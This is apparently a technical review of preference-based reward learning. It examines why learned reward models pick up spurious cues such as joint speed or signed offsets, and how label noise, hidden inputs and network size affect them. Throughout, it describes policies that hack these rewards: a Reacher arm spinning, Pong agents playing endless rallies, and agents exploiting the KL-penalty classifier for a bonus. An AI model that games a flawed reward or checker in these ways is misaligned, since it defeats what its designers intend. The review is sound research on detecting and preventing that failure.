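The Itch Scratching robot turns the last joints of its arm in circles and almost never scratches the itch. The reward model's gradients were large and positive for two components of the offset between tool and itch, and for two inputs that correspond to the last two joints. Judging by their place in the list of inputs, the joint inputs are commands to turn the joints rather than the joints' angles. The true reward penalises large commands in either direction, but the model rewarded commands in one direction, so the robot got more reward by continuing to turn. This resembles the error in Feeding, where the model also used a signed number although the true reward depends on the number's size.

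The model also failed to learn what a scratch is. A scratch counts only if all of these conditions hold:

- the tool touches the arm within a certain radius of the itch
- the point of contact has moved more than a set distance since the previous contact
- the force does not exceed a maximum

The inputs included the tool's current and previous positions, its offset from the itch and its force, so the model had all the information it needed. But none of these inputs is good or bad on its own. Moving the tool helps only while it touches the itch, and pressing helps only if the tool also moves. Still, trajectories in which the tool stays near the itch usually contain more scratches, so closeness alone can rank many pairs correctly. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learned simple cues like this, which involve a few variables and persist throughout a trajectory. The saliency map supports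 this explanation, because the gradient for each input stayed roughly constant over time when it should have varied with the situation.

Giving the model one more input, which indicated whether the robot had just completed a scratch, sharply improved performance. More comparisons, a larger network and the removal of distractors had all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. But this solution requires a programmer to write the hardest part of the reward by hand, which reward learning is supposed to avoid.

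### Deleting the distractors

In the first version of the study, Tien and colleagues started with almost no distractors. They designed a few features that correspond directly to terms of the true reward, and fitted a linear model to 2,000 comparisons. They chose pairs at least 60 places apart in a ranking of 120 trajectories to make every comparison clear-cut. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded 99.7 percent of the time in Feeding and 90.7 percent in Itch Scratching. They did less well in Reacher, with a return of −18.5 (a good return is about −3.8), probably because the designed features left out the size of the actions.

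When the researchers added the raw state (joint angles, positions and forces) to these features, the policies got worse, even though the model still had every feature it had used successfully. De Haan and colleagues had found the same symptom in imitation learning.

In the expanded version, the researchers started with the full list of inputs and removed distractors. In Reacher, the policy's performance rose almost linearly as they did so. With all the distractors gone, the saliency map mostly showed a penalty for the torque that the model had previously rewarded. This suggests that the distractors had also distorted what the model learned about a causal feature.

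In Feeding, deleting the distractors did not improve the results. The main error there involves the offset between spoon and mouth, which is a causal feature, so the error remains after every distractor is deleted. Masking cannot remove this error because a reward model for feeding needs the spoon's position relative to the mouth, whereas a designer can delete joint speed because the true reward does not depend on it.

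A causal feature that the model has learned in the wrong form needs a different remedy. The designer could supply the distance itself in place of the signed offset, or add comparisons in which the spoon is behind the head. Suppose one 25-step clip shows the spoon at d = +0.3 and another at d = −0.1. A labeller prefers the second, but the learned reward is higher for the first by 25 · 0.4 = 10. The loss on that label is about 10, compared with about 0.7 for a random guess, so even a few such pairs would push the model strongly towards the correct form. Both remedies require someone to have anticipated or seen the failure.

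Separating causal inputs from distractors is also difficult, even with the formula for the true reward. Tien and colleagues list the spoon's current position in Feeding as a distractor and its previous position as causal, but that formula uses both, presumably to calculate the spoon's speed. Deleting the current position may have removed information the model needed, which could be another reason performance did not improve.

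### HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander

Reward learning had worked on simulated robots before. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that has to move forward as fast as possible. From nine poor demonstrations, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, T-REX produced a policy that covered 46.9. From 24 better demonstrations, the best of which covered 89.9, it produced a policy that covered 143.4. A policy trained on the true reward covered 199.1.

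Tien and colleagues ran their own procedure on HalfCheetah with training sets of three sizes. For comparison, the policy trained on the true reward had a true return of 3,447.

| Comparisons | Validation accuracy | True return, trained on learned reward | Model's rating of that policy | Model's rating of the policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,627 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
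| 7,140 | 99.3% | 2,968 | 684 | 676 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 1,237 | 191 | 816 |

With the smallest set, as in the robot arm tasks, the model was accurate but rated the worse policy higher. With the largest set, the policy trained on the learned reward was even worse, but the model rated the good policy more than four times as high as this one. The learned reward therefore ranked the two policies correctly, and reinforcement learning had failed to optimize it. Success rates alone would have suggested that reward learning failed in both cases.

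The researchers attribute the better learned reward in HalfCheetah to the task's simplicity. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as a single input. A network that learns to reward speed is therefore correct in HalfCheetah but not in Reacher.

T-REX also had an advantage over the Reacher model because its network did not have to learn the penalty for large torques. Its agents received the simulator's standard penalty in addition to the learned reward. T-REX still sometimes did poorly when the goal was simple. Ant, a four-legged robot, also has to move forward as fast as possible, but the T-REX policy covered only 7.3 when the best of 40 demonstrations covered 54.6.

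In Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft has to come down gently on a landing pad. A reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons ranked 94.3 percent of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward. The reward model again gave the worse policy a higher score, −1.4 compared with −6.3.

The form of the causal inputs is a more likely cause of this failure than distractors. Unlike in Reacher, distractors cannot explain much here, because only one of the nine inputs, the craft's rotation speed, is not causal. The true reward uses a score that falls with the craft's distance from the pad, its speed and its tilt, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. The model receives position, velocity and tilt as signed numbers, so it has to learn that flying or leaning too far to either side is bad, much as the Feeding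 model had to learn that being on either side of the mouth is bad.

The reward at each step is also the change in this score, less a small cost for firing the engines. When the changes are added up over an episode, everything in between cancels:

total reward = final score − starting score − engine costs

The labels therefore depend mainly on how an episode ends. The model has to divide the episode's total among individual steps without receiving the previous step's score, although the craft's velocity gives some indication of that score. Nobody has tested which of these difficulties matters most.

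### Tasks built around a distractor

In Reacher, speed correlated with reward by accident. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately built such correlations into a benchmark in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of its six tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stays still. If the training examples show agents that walk straight to the goal and stop, still water indicates success as well as being at the goal does. An agent trained on a reward for still water can collect it by stopping anywhere.

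Ordinary preference learning gave results that varied widely from run to run. Over five runs, the average return was 12.9 with a standard deviation of 8.2 on an empty grid, and 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 on a grid with lava to avoid. Chen and colleagues found that the averages depended mostly on how many of the five reward models had learned the wrong goal, as one would expect if the training data fit both goals and the random start decides between them. Averages over three runs, such as the 60 percent for Feeding, could hide a similar mix of good and bad reward models.

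Another water task adds obstacles that randomly appear in the agent's way. When the agent has to wait in front of one, the water settles far from the goal, so the training data contain some of the counterexamples that the empty grid lacks. The average return was 7.2, lower than on the empty grid. Because the obstacles also make the task harder for the agent, the comparison does not show whether they helped the reward model.

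Later work has also tried to remove distractors without a list of them. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added many random inputs to the state in five simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah. Their program starts by cutting 80 percent of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward model. After every 100 updates, it cuts the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the loss is most sensitive to them. Over time, the connections concentrate on the inputs that help predict the labels. The method matched or beat four other ways of thinning out a network, as long as the program also pruned the networks that learn the policy.

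The added inputs were independent random numbers, so they had no lasting correlation with the labels. Joint speed in Reacher did have a lasting correlation with them, so a program that keeps any input that helps predict the labels might well keep joint speed.

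## Label noise, hidden features, network size and data amount

In the main robot experiments, every label was correct and the reward model received all the information it needed to calculate the true reward. Few real projects have either advantage, so Tien and colleagues also tested faulty labels and incomplete inputs, along with larger networks and different numbers of comparisons.

### Simulated mistakes

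A program that generates synthetic labels can also imitate human error. Tien and colleagues took their method from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences. The simulated labeller adds up the true rewards r_t in a clip of H steps, with a discount γ that can reduce the weight of earlier steps:

S = Σ γ^(H − t) · r_t

It then prefers clip A to clip B with probability

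P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (S_A − S_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings, γ and β. When γ is 1, all steps count equally, and a lower value imitates a person who mostly remembers the end of the clip. When β is 0, the labeller guesses, and as β grows, it picks the better clip more reliably. Tien and colleagues used four imperfect labellers.

| Labeller | Departure from perfect labelling | Effect on the labels |
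|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often wrong when the totals are close, almost never when they are far apart |
| Myopic | γ = 0.99 | A step 100 steps before the end has 37% of the weight of the last step |
| Skipping | Discards a pair if both totals are below a threshold | No wrong labels, but no comparisons between two poor trajectories |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of labels | Wrong equally often on easy and hard pairs |

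The stochastic labeller makes few mistakes. It picks the worse of two trajectories 27 percent of the time when their total rewards differ by 1, but less than 1 percent of the time when they differ by 5. It mislabelled 2.7 percent of pairs in a set of 7,140 comparisons and 2.9 percent in a set of 52,326. The resulting policies still did worse than those trained on perfect labels, and the larger set produced worse policies than the smaller one.

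Validation accuracy did not reveal this problem. With noisy labels, a reward model with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to a lower true return and success rate than one trained on fewer comparisons, which reached 98.5 percent.

The researchers measured almost equal shares of wrong labels in the smaller and larger sets, although they had suggested in the first version of the study that a larger set contains more near-identical trajectories and so a larger share of wrong labels. Equal shares are to be expected, because drawing more trajectories from the same source adds close and distant pairs in the same proportion. The number of wrong labels grew from about 195 to about 1,500, but the number of correct ones grew just as fast, so the harm from the larger set remains unexplained. The stochastic labeller errs with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, so a wrong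 assumption about the noise is not the cause either.

A few labelling errors can do damage, possibly because they fall on the most informative pairs. Suppose a causal feature ranks every pair correctly and a distractor ranks 98 percent correctly, giving the causal feature an advantage of 2 percentage points. Reversing 3 percent of all labels at random reduces that advantage only to 1.9 points. But suppose instead that the labeller errs only on the pairs where the two features disagree, because those pairs are close, and gets 40 percent of them wrong. The advantage then falls to 0.4 points, even though about 99 percent of all labels are still correct. Tien and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that noise and distractors compound each other in Feeding, as expected if noise makes distractors harder to rule out.

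Lee and colleagues tested their simulated labellers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with reward models that kept receiving new labels as the policy trained. Wrong labels often led to poor performance there too. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes every label less certain, did not help. But on Quadruped, a four-legged walker, skipping poor pairs or marking near-equal pairs as ties worked better than perfect labels. A perfect labeller must pick a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, which may teach the model distinctions that don't matter. Lee and colleagues did not examine which features their models relied on, so the harm from wrong labels in their tasks may have been unrelated to spurious cues.

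Researchers now test much heavier noise. *TREND* (2025) reverses 20, 30 or 40 percent of labels, and also uses labels from a vision-language model. Random reversals are comparatively easy to overcome. If a labeller prefers A with probability P and a program then reverses a fraction ε of the labels, A wins with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) · P

This stays above one half whenever P does, if ε is below one half, so with enough labels the errors average out. Errors that depend on the content of the clips do not average out, because the labeller makes the same mistake each time. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies these content-dependent errors, and notes that existing noise-resistant methods had shown good results on labels reversed with a fixed probability.

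### Labels from people

The contractors who labelled Atari clips for Ibarz and colleagues made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of cases. To measure the effect of such mistakes, the researchers added errors to synthetic labels at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10 percent had little effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few comparisons are informative.

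The training loss may explain some of this resilience. Ibarz and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, allowed for one random answer in ten by replacing the predicted probability P with 0.9 · P + 0.05. This limits the loss from any single label to −log 0.05, or about 3.0. The robot experiments used P unchanged, so a label that contradicts a predicted reward difference of 10 adds about 10 to the loss, and a few wrong labels can influence the model more.

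Random mistakes account for only part of the difference between human and synthetic labels. Human labels gave better results in Beam Rider and similar results in most games, but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward therefore sometimes favored missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The instructions may have contributed, since the contractors were to judge only what happened in each 1.7-second clip. A clip that shows a hit may end before the resulting point.

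In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished death, which does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage exploration, but Ibarz and colleagues found that these labels created "reward pits" in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

Faulty labels and spurious cues can lead to the same behaviour, but a contractor's choice between two well-chosen clips could show which is responsible. In Pong, one clip could show a deliberate miss followed by an easy hit, and the other a rally that wins a point. If the contractor prefers the first clip, the labels are wrong. If the contractor prefers the second but the reward model does not score it higher, the model has learned something the contractor did not intend. Ibarz and colleagues did not make this comparison,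 and both causes may have contributed to the Pong result, because additional human labels improved the score significantly. In Montezuma's Revenge, it is debatable whether the labels were wrong, since many people would count staying alive as good play.

More recent human labels disagree with the true reward even more often. In one task, Adroit, a simulated robot hand, must turn a pen to a given position. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60 percent of comparisons in one dataset for this task and 55 percent in another. The paper describes this as noise, but random labels would be wrong only half the time. If the datasets are large enough to rule out chance, the labellers were probably judging by something other than the true reward, such as how smooth the movement looked.

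The same paper added random errors to the labels for a four-legged robot. Every preference-based method got worse as the error rate approached 50 percent, and the advantage of the paper's own method shrank. Random errors imitate careless labellers, so the experiment does not show what happens when labellers consistently pursue a different goal.

### Food that the reward model cannot detect

A labeller may also judge by something missing from the reward model's inputs. Tien and colleagues tested this in the Feeding task by giving the reward model only the simulator's default inputs, which do not include the pieces of food. The labels still depended on whether the food reached the person's mouth.

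| Reward used to train the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned, with all causal features as input | 97.3% |
| Learned, with the food hidden | 4.0% |
| True reward, with the food hidden from the policy | 99.0% |

With the food hidden, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Saliency maps showed that the reward model put more weight on one joint angle and two components of the action, none of which should have earned reward. It also put more weight on one component of the offset between spoon and mouth, a causal feature that was still visible.

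The last row of the table shows that the task was still possible with the restricted view. A policy can do without information about the food because the simulator uses that information to calculate the reward. Suppose that a level spoon delivers the food in 90 percent of attempts and a tilted one in 20 percent, and that each delivery earns a reward of 1. The level spoon then earns 0.9 on average and the tilted one 0.2, so training favours carrying the spoon level even though the policy never detects whether it is empty. Once the policy has learned to do this, it no longer needs the reward.

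The reward model's only input is the recording, which doesn't show whether there is food on the spoon. If two recordings both show the spoon at the mouth but only one spoon has food on it, the label will favour that recording for a reason missing from the input, which amounts to label noise. The model could still have learned a useful reward, such as one for keeping the spoon level, and Tien and colleagues point out that a good reward based only on the visible inputs exists.

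The training data probably did little to steer the model toward that reward. The bad trajectories came from random actions, which spill food but also keep the spoon away from the mouth, so the spoon's distance from the mouth would by itself explain many of the labels. The spoon's tilt counts as a distractor in this task, but when the food is hidden, tilt becomes one of the best clues to a spill. Deleting it along with the other distractors could then make the reward model worse.

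The paper does not explain why the 97.3 percent in the first row is so far above the main experiment's 60.3 percent. Its tables report how far each policy strayed from the reward model's training data, and the value for the 97.3 percent policy is 4.732. The same value appears in the network size experiment, apparently for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, much larger than the one in the main experiment. If both values belong to the same model, the larger network may explain the better result.

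### Larger networks

Larger networks steadily improved the policy only in Feeding with 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher with the same number of comparisons, a larger network helped at first, but the largest network produced a worse policy than the smallest. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks made the policies worse. Tien and colleagues tuned the training settings for each network and each amount of data, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

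A larger network can represent the correct reward more closely, but it can also represent more wrong rewards that fit the same labels. Whether the extra capacity helps depends on whether the data includes cases where those rewards differ. In this experiment, validation accuracy tended to agree with the policy's performance, so an ordinary validation check would have revealed many of the bad choices of network size. The same check had failed when the labels were noisy.

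### More comparisons

With perfect labels, the effect of more data varied from task to task. The results for 52,326 comparisons are those of the main experiment.

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 5.7% |
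| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 43.7% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% |

More comparisons clearly helped in Feeding but barely helped in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the largest set of comparisons gave by far the worst true return, although the success rate rose slightly. Each figure is an average over three runs, so one run in which the arm spun very fast could have caused most of the drop. For example, two runs with returns near −12 and a third near −104 would produce the reported average. The Reacher result shows that more data may not prevent a bad reward, but it is only weak evidence that more data causes the problem.

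The largest set also contains less information than its size suggests. It has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest set, but they come from only eight times as many trajectories (324 versus 40). When the labels are perfect, a program can sort 324 trajectories with at most 2,405 comparisons, and the remaining 50,000 or so labels follow from the ranking. Chen and colleagues sort this way to reduce the number of labels they need, but they warn that their method may be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory and mislabel many other pairs.

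Adding trajectories from the same source also does not add the missing kinds of behaviour. The three Feeding sets may all lack a spoon behind the person's head. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* also reports that, in robot tasks with 200 to 2,000 comparisons, methods that learned from preferences alone soon stopped improving. The paper attributes this to additional samples reinforcing the spurious features.

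In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) changed the mix of clips in HalfCheetah by varying how long the agent trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training produced better agents during reward learning, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished, frozen reward did worse. The experiment used ten runs at each setting and five new policies per run.

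In an example with 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore learned little about the transition from bad running to good, which a new policy has to go through. They found no significant effect of this kind in small environments where the model learned a reward for each state separately.

### A ready-made scratch indicator

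Adding the scratch indicator was the only change that sharply improved Itch Scratching. The model could have calculated the indicator from its other inputs but had not learned how to combine them. In Feeding, by contrast, the model lacked information about the hidden food.

A simplified case shows why a model may not learn the combination. Suppose a step earns 1 if the tool is both touching the itch and moving, and 0 otherwise. A model that gives 0.5 for touching and 0.5 for moving is correct when both happen or neither does. Adding noise to an expert's behaviour tends to make touching and scratching rarer together, so this model could rank many trajectories correctly. But it also gives 0.5 for waving the tool in the air, and if waving is easier than scratching, an agent can collect that reward at every step.

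With the indicator, the model can represent the correct reward for scratching with one weight on one input. The indicator combines contact, movement and a limit on force. Tien and colleagues added it as a whole, so their experiment does not show whether the network had failed to combine a particular pair of these or all three.

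## What policy training does with a spurious cue

A spurious cue does no damage until a policy trains on the reward model that uses it. Suppose a trick changes the cue without making progress on the task. It appears in one of every 10,000 steps in the training data, and the model overrates each such step by 5. The trick adds only 0.0005 to the model's average error per step, both on the training data and on a test set from the same source. If doing the task earns less than 5 per step, training pushes the policy towards the trick. Once the policy performs the trick at every step, the average error is 5, which is 10,000 times as large. Test accuracy stays the same because the test set still contains the old behaviour.

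This happened with the Reacher arm that learned to spin, where the cue was joint speed. Training can look successful at first because the cue tracks task performance in ordinary behaviour, so the policy improves on both.

### Frozen reward models in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the model, even though a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The published training curves show one run per game, so they do not show how often this happens.

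The researchers had also compared the learned reward with the true reward, summing each over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In most games the two agreed reasonably well, especially over the longer stretches. But the play used for this check came from the successful agent, so, like a test set, it did not include the states that a new agent would find.

The displayed score cannot explain these failures, because a black rectangle covered it. Ibarz and colleagues suspect that the models gave rewards at slightly the wrong time. A label on a 25-step clip constrains only the clip's total reward, so a model can reward an event a few steps early. For example, it might reward the player for coming within reach of a key instead of for picking it up. In ordinary play both events fall in the same clip, but an agent that steps towards the key and back could collect the reward repeatedly without taking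 the key. Nobody has checked whether the three agents did something like this.

Christiano and colleagues found a different failure in Pong when they collected all 5,000 labels at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers explain that early labels capture only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour later changes. An untrained player misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so early clips mainly contrast losing a point with not losing one. A reward of −1 for each lost point and 0 for everything else would fit nearly all of these labels. Under that reward, an endless rally and a perfect win both earn 0, so scoring brings the agent no extra reward. In T-REX's long Pong games, by contrast, the reward model had probably learned to favour length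 itself.

Saliency maps linked the failures of the Reacher and Feeding robots to particular inputs. Neither Atari study traced its failures to an input in this way. The Atari results show that a policy can exploit a frozen reward model, but they are not evidence that spurious cues are usually the reason.

### EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for comparing rewards without training a policy. The distance is unaffected by two changes that never alter which policy is best: multiplying the reward by a positive number, and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a long episode, these additions cancel except for a term that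 depends on the starting state.

EPIC removes the shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action, and E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is

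EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A distance of 0 means perfect correlation, 0.707 means none, and 1 means that the rewards are exact opposites.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards on the reward model's training states and again on states from policy training. The correlations in the table were calculated with the formula.

| Reward model | EPIC, training states | ρ | EPIC, policy's states | ρ |
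|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network (layers of 128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
| Larger network (three layers of 256) | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.95 | 0.130 | 0.97 |
| Feeding, stochastic labeller | 0.136 | 0.96 | 0.164 | 0.95 |
| Feeding, all causal features | 0.165 | 0.95 | 0.309 | 0.81 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.06 | 0.699 | 0.02 |

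The larger network's output was slightly closer to the true reward on the training states, but it did not correlate with the true reward on the policy's states. Anyone who chose between the two networks by their fit to the training data would have picked the wrong one.

Noisy labels produced the same reversal on a much smaller scale. The model trained on them was closer to the true reward than the other model was on the training states and further from it on the policy's states, but all four correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97. The two models were further from each other (0.220 on the training states and 0.209 on the policy's states) than either was from the true reward, so they made different errors.

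Hiding the food gave no reversal. The model with the food hidden was almost uncorrelated with the true reward even on its training states, and its distance from the model with all causal features was about as large (0.685 and 0.697). In this case, checking the model on the old data would have exposed the fault.

The choice of states can affect the measured distance more than label noise does. The perfect-label model and the model with all causal features both have a distance of 0.165 on the training states and are probably the same model. But their distances on the policy's states are 0.130 and 0.309, presumably because the two comparisons used different policies.

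Gleave and colleagues proved that a low EPIC distance limits regret, but the proof depends on the coverage distribution:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · EPIC / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, each reward's best policy takes no transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. For the trick in the opening example, K would have to be at least 10,000. If the policy reaches states that the coverage distribution lacks, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee. A low distance on the old data therefore gives little protection against the failures described here.

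Later papers found further problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's adjustment step evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. These errors affect even the distances on training states, because the formula combines states and actions at random. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The EPIC distance can also grow without policies getting noticeably worse. McKinney and colleagues saw this in a 10-by-10 grid, where the distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 training steps but new policies trained on the learned reward performed about as well as before.

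### How far the policy moves

Tien and colleagues also estimated how far each policy had moved from the reward model's training data. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the frequency of a state and action in the training data and q(x) its frequency under the policy, then

KL(q‖p) = average of log(q(x) / p(x)) over the policy's data

Counting these frequencies directly is impossible when states are continuous, so the researchers trained a network on 50 trajectories from each source to tell which source a state-action pair x came from. If the network gives probability c that the policy produced x, then log(c / (1 − c)) estimates log(q(x) / p(x)). They averaged this estimate over the policy's data, averaged its negative over the training data, and added the two averages.

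The estimate was usually higher when the reward model had a known problem, as expected if optimising a faulty reward drives the policy into unfamiliar states.

| Task | Problem | Estimate without it | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Food hidden | 4.7 | 45.7 |
| Itch Scratching | No scratch indicator | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Itch Scratching | Distractors | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Feeding | Distractors | 7.0 | 4.7 |
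| Feeding, with distractors | Noisy labels | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | Noisy labels | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | Noisy labels | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | Noisy labels | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The Feeding and Reacher results run opposite to the expected direction. The Feeding result is less surprising given that deleting the distractors did not improve the Feeding policy either. The Reacher result is harder to explain, because noisy labels generally gave worse policies but coincided with a slightly smaller shift in Reacher.

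Network size had no consistent effect. A larger network raised the estimate from 22.2 to 88.9 in one pair of Reacher models but lowered it from 64.2 to 57.7 in another. In Feeding, the larger network raised it from 4.7 to 9.9 in one pair and from 25.4 to 32.8 in another, even though larger networks improved the Feeding policy when comparisons were plentiful.

An estimate as large as 45.7 shows that the classifier separated the two sources completely, but it does not measure how far apart they were. It corresponds to average odds of more than a billion to one in each direction, which a classifier could not learn from 100 trajectories. An estimate of 4.7 corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1, which a classifier could learn from that many.

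A shift is also not harmful in itself. The training data ranged from expert to random behaviour, so a classifier could probably recognise an excellent policy too, because it wouldn't be clumsy.

### A penalty for leaving the training data

If bad policies stray from the training data, a penalty for straying might prevent them. In theory it should work. A policy that maximises the learned return r minus λ times the KL divergence would choose each course of behaviour x with a frequency proportional to

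p(x) · exp(r(x) / λ)

Suppose a trick makes up 0.01 percent of the training behaviour and has a predicted return 10 higher than everything else. With λ = 1, the best policy under the penalty uses the trick 69 percent of the time. This drops to 1.5 percent with λ = 2 and 0.03 percent with λ = 10.

Tien and colleagues subtracted such a penalty from the learned reward, using a classifier they had trained beforehand and did not update. They tried λ = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The penalty did not help at any strength, and the policies got worse. They conclude that the agent exploited the classifier as well as the reward model.

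The formula for the penalty makes this plausible. If the agent finds an odd state that the classifier misclassifies as training data with high confidence, the estimated log ratio is negative, and subtracting it gives the agent a bonus. With a log ratio of −20 and λ = 10, the bonus is 200 per step. Even an exact penalty, if strong, would have pulled the policy towards clumsy behaviour in this experiment, because most of the training data contained random actions.

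*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests a related penalty, which also uses a classifier to estimate how far a policy's states and actions have moved, in this case from those of a reference policy. Training with the penalty gave better true reward in every environment in the study. The paper recommends the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio q/p, over the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a policy turns the one-in-10,000 trick into its only behaviour, the KL divergence is 9.2 and the χ² divergence is 9,999.

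*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the guarantee behind this method. If the faulty reward has standard deviation σ and correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, a penalty of strength σ√(1 − r²) gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The strength is 0.44σ when r = 0.9. A designer who doesn't have the true reward has to guess r.

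Several differences could explain why this penalty succeeded and the other failed. *Correlated Proxies* follows Ho and Ermon's method and keeps training the classifier alongside the policy, so an agent cannot exploit the same mistake for long. It also starts from a single reference policy, whereas Tien and colleagues' data mixed good and random behaviour. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

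### Fresh labels during training

The other remedy is to keep labelling the policy's current behaviour. When the agent finds a trick, clips of it appear among the comparisons, and the labels mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. With fresh labels, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but the score then recovered. Christiano and colleagues likewise concluded from the Pong rallies that labelling has to continue throughout training.

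Tien and colleagues got a different result. They started with a reward model and policy trained on their existing data. In each round they recorded 10 trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one of them, and trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds the test error was very low, but the policy still performed badly.

| | Christiano and colleagues (Atari) | Ibarz and colleagues | Tien and colleagues |
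|---|---|---|---|
| What the labels compare | 25-step clips | 25-step clips | Whole trajectories |
| Source of the first labels | Untrained policy | Policy trained on demonstrations | Expert with added noise |
| Old labels | Keeps only the latest 3,000 | Keeps all | Keeps all |
| Reward model | Average of three networks | One network | One network |

The type of task does not explain the disagreement. Christiano and colleagues also trained a Reacher arm using 700 labels collected during training, and it nearly matched an arm trained on the true reward. But they had removed the torque penalty from that reward, which left a simpler function to learn. Old labels and a single network do not seem to be the problem either, because Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and used one network.

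A shortage of new labels is also unlikely. If Tien and colleagues began with their largest set, each round added 10 · 324 + 45 = 3,285 comparisons, and the new labels outnumbered the old after 16 rounds. But only 45 of each round's comparisons, about 1 percent, were between two new trajectories. In the others, the reward model could rank a bad new policy below the old data by penalising anything distinctive about it, without learning what good behaviour is. Further training could then lead the policy to another bad behaviour that the model rewards.

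Clip length may matter more. A label on a short clip shows roughly when something good or bad happened, while a label on a whole trajectory does not, so the model has to infer the timing. The interval between updates may matter too. Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model after every 100,000 steps of policy training, while Tien and colleagues trained the policy for 100 iterations between updates. If an iteration is one batch, that interval would be 1.92 million steps in the care tasks, at 19,200 steps per batch, but only 40,000 in Reacher, at 400 steps per batch, so a long interval could not explain a failure in Reacher.

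The evidence that misidentification continued is also weaker than in their main experiment. A policy that has not caught up with a changing reward can perform poorly even when test error is low. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that the updated model still preferred the bad policy to a good one.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

The frozen reward models that failed in Atari had received fresh labels throughout their original training runs. Those labels protected the policy that trained alongside each model, but they did not remove the errors that a new policy could find. A policy trained from scratch may visit states that the first policy had stopped visiting or never reached.

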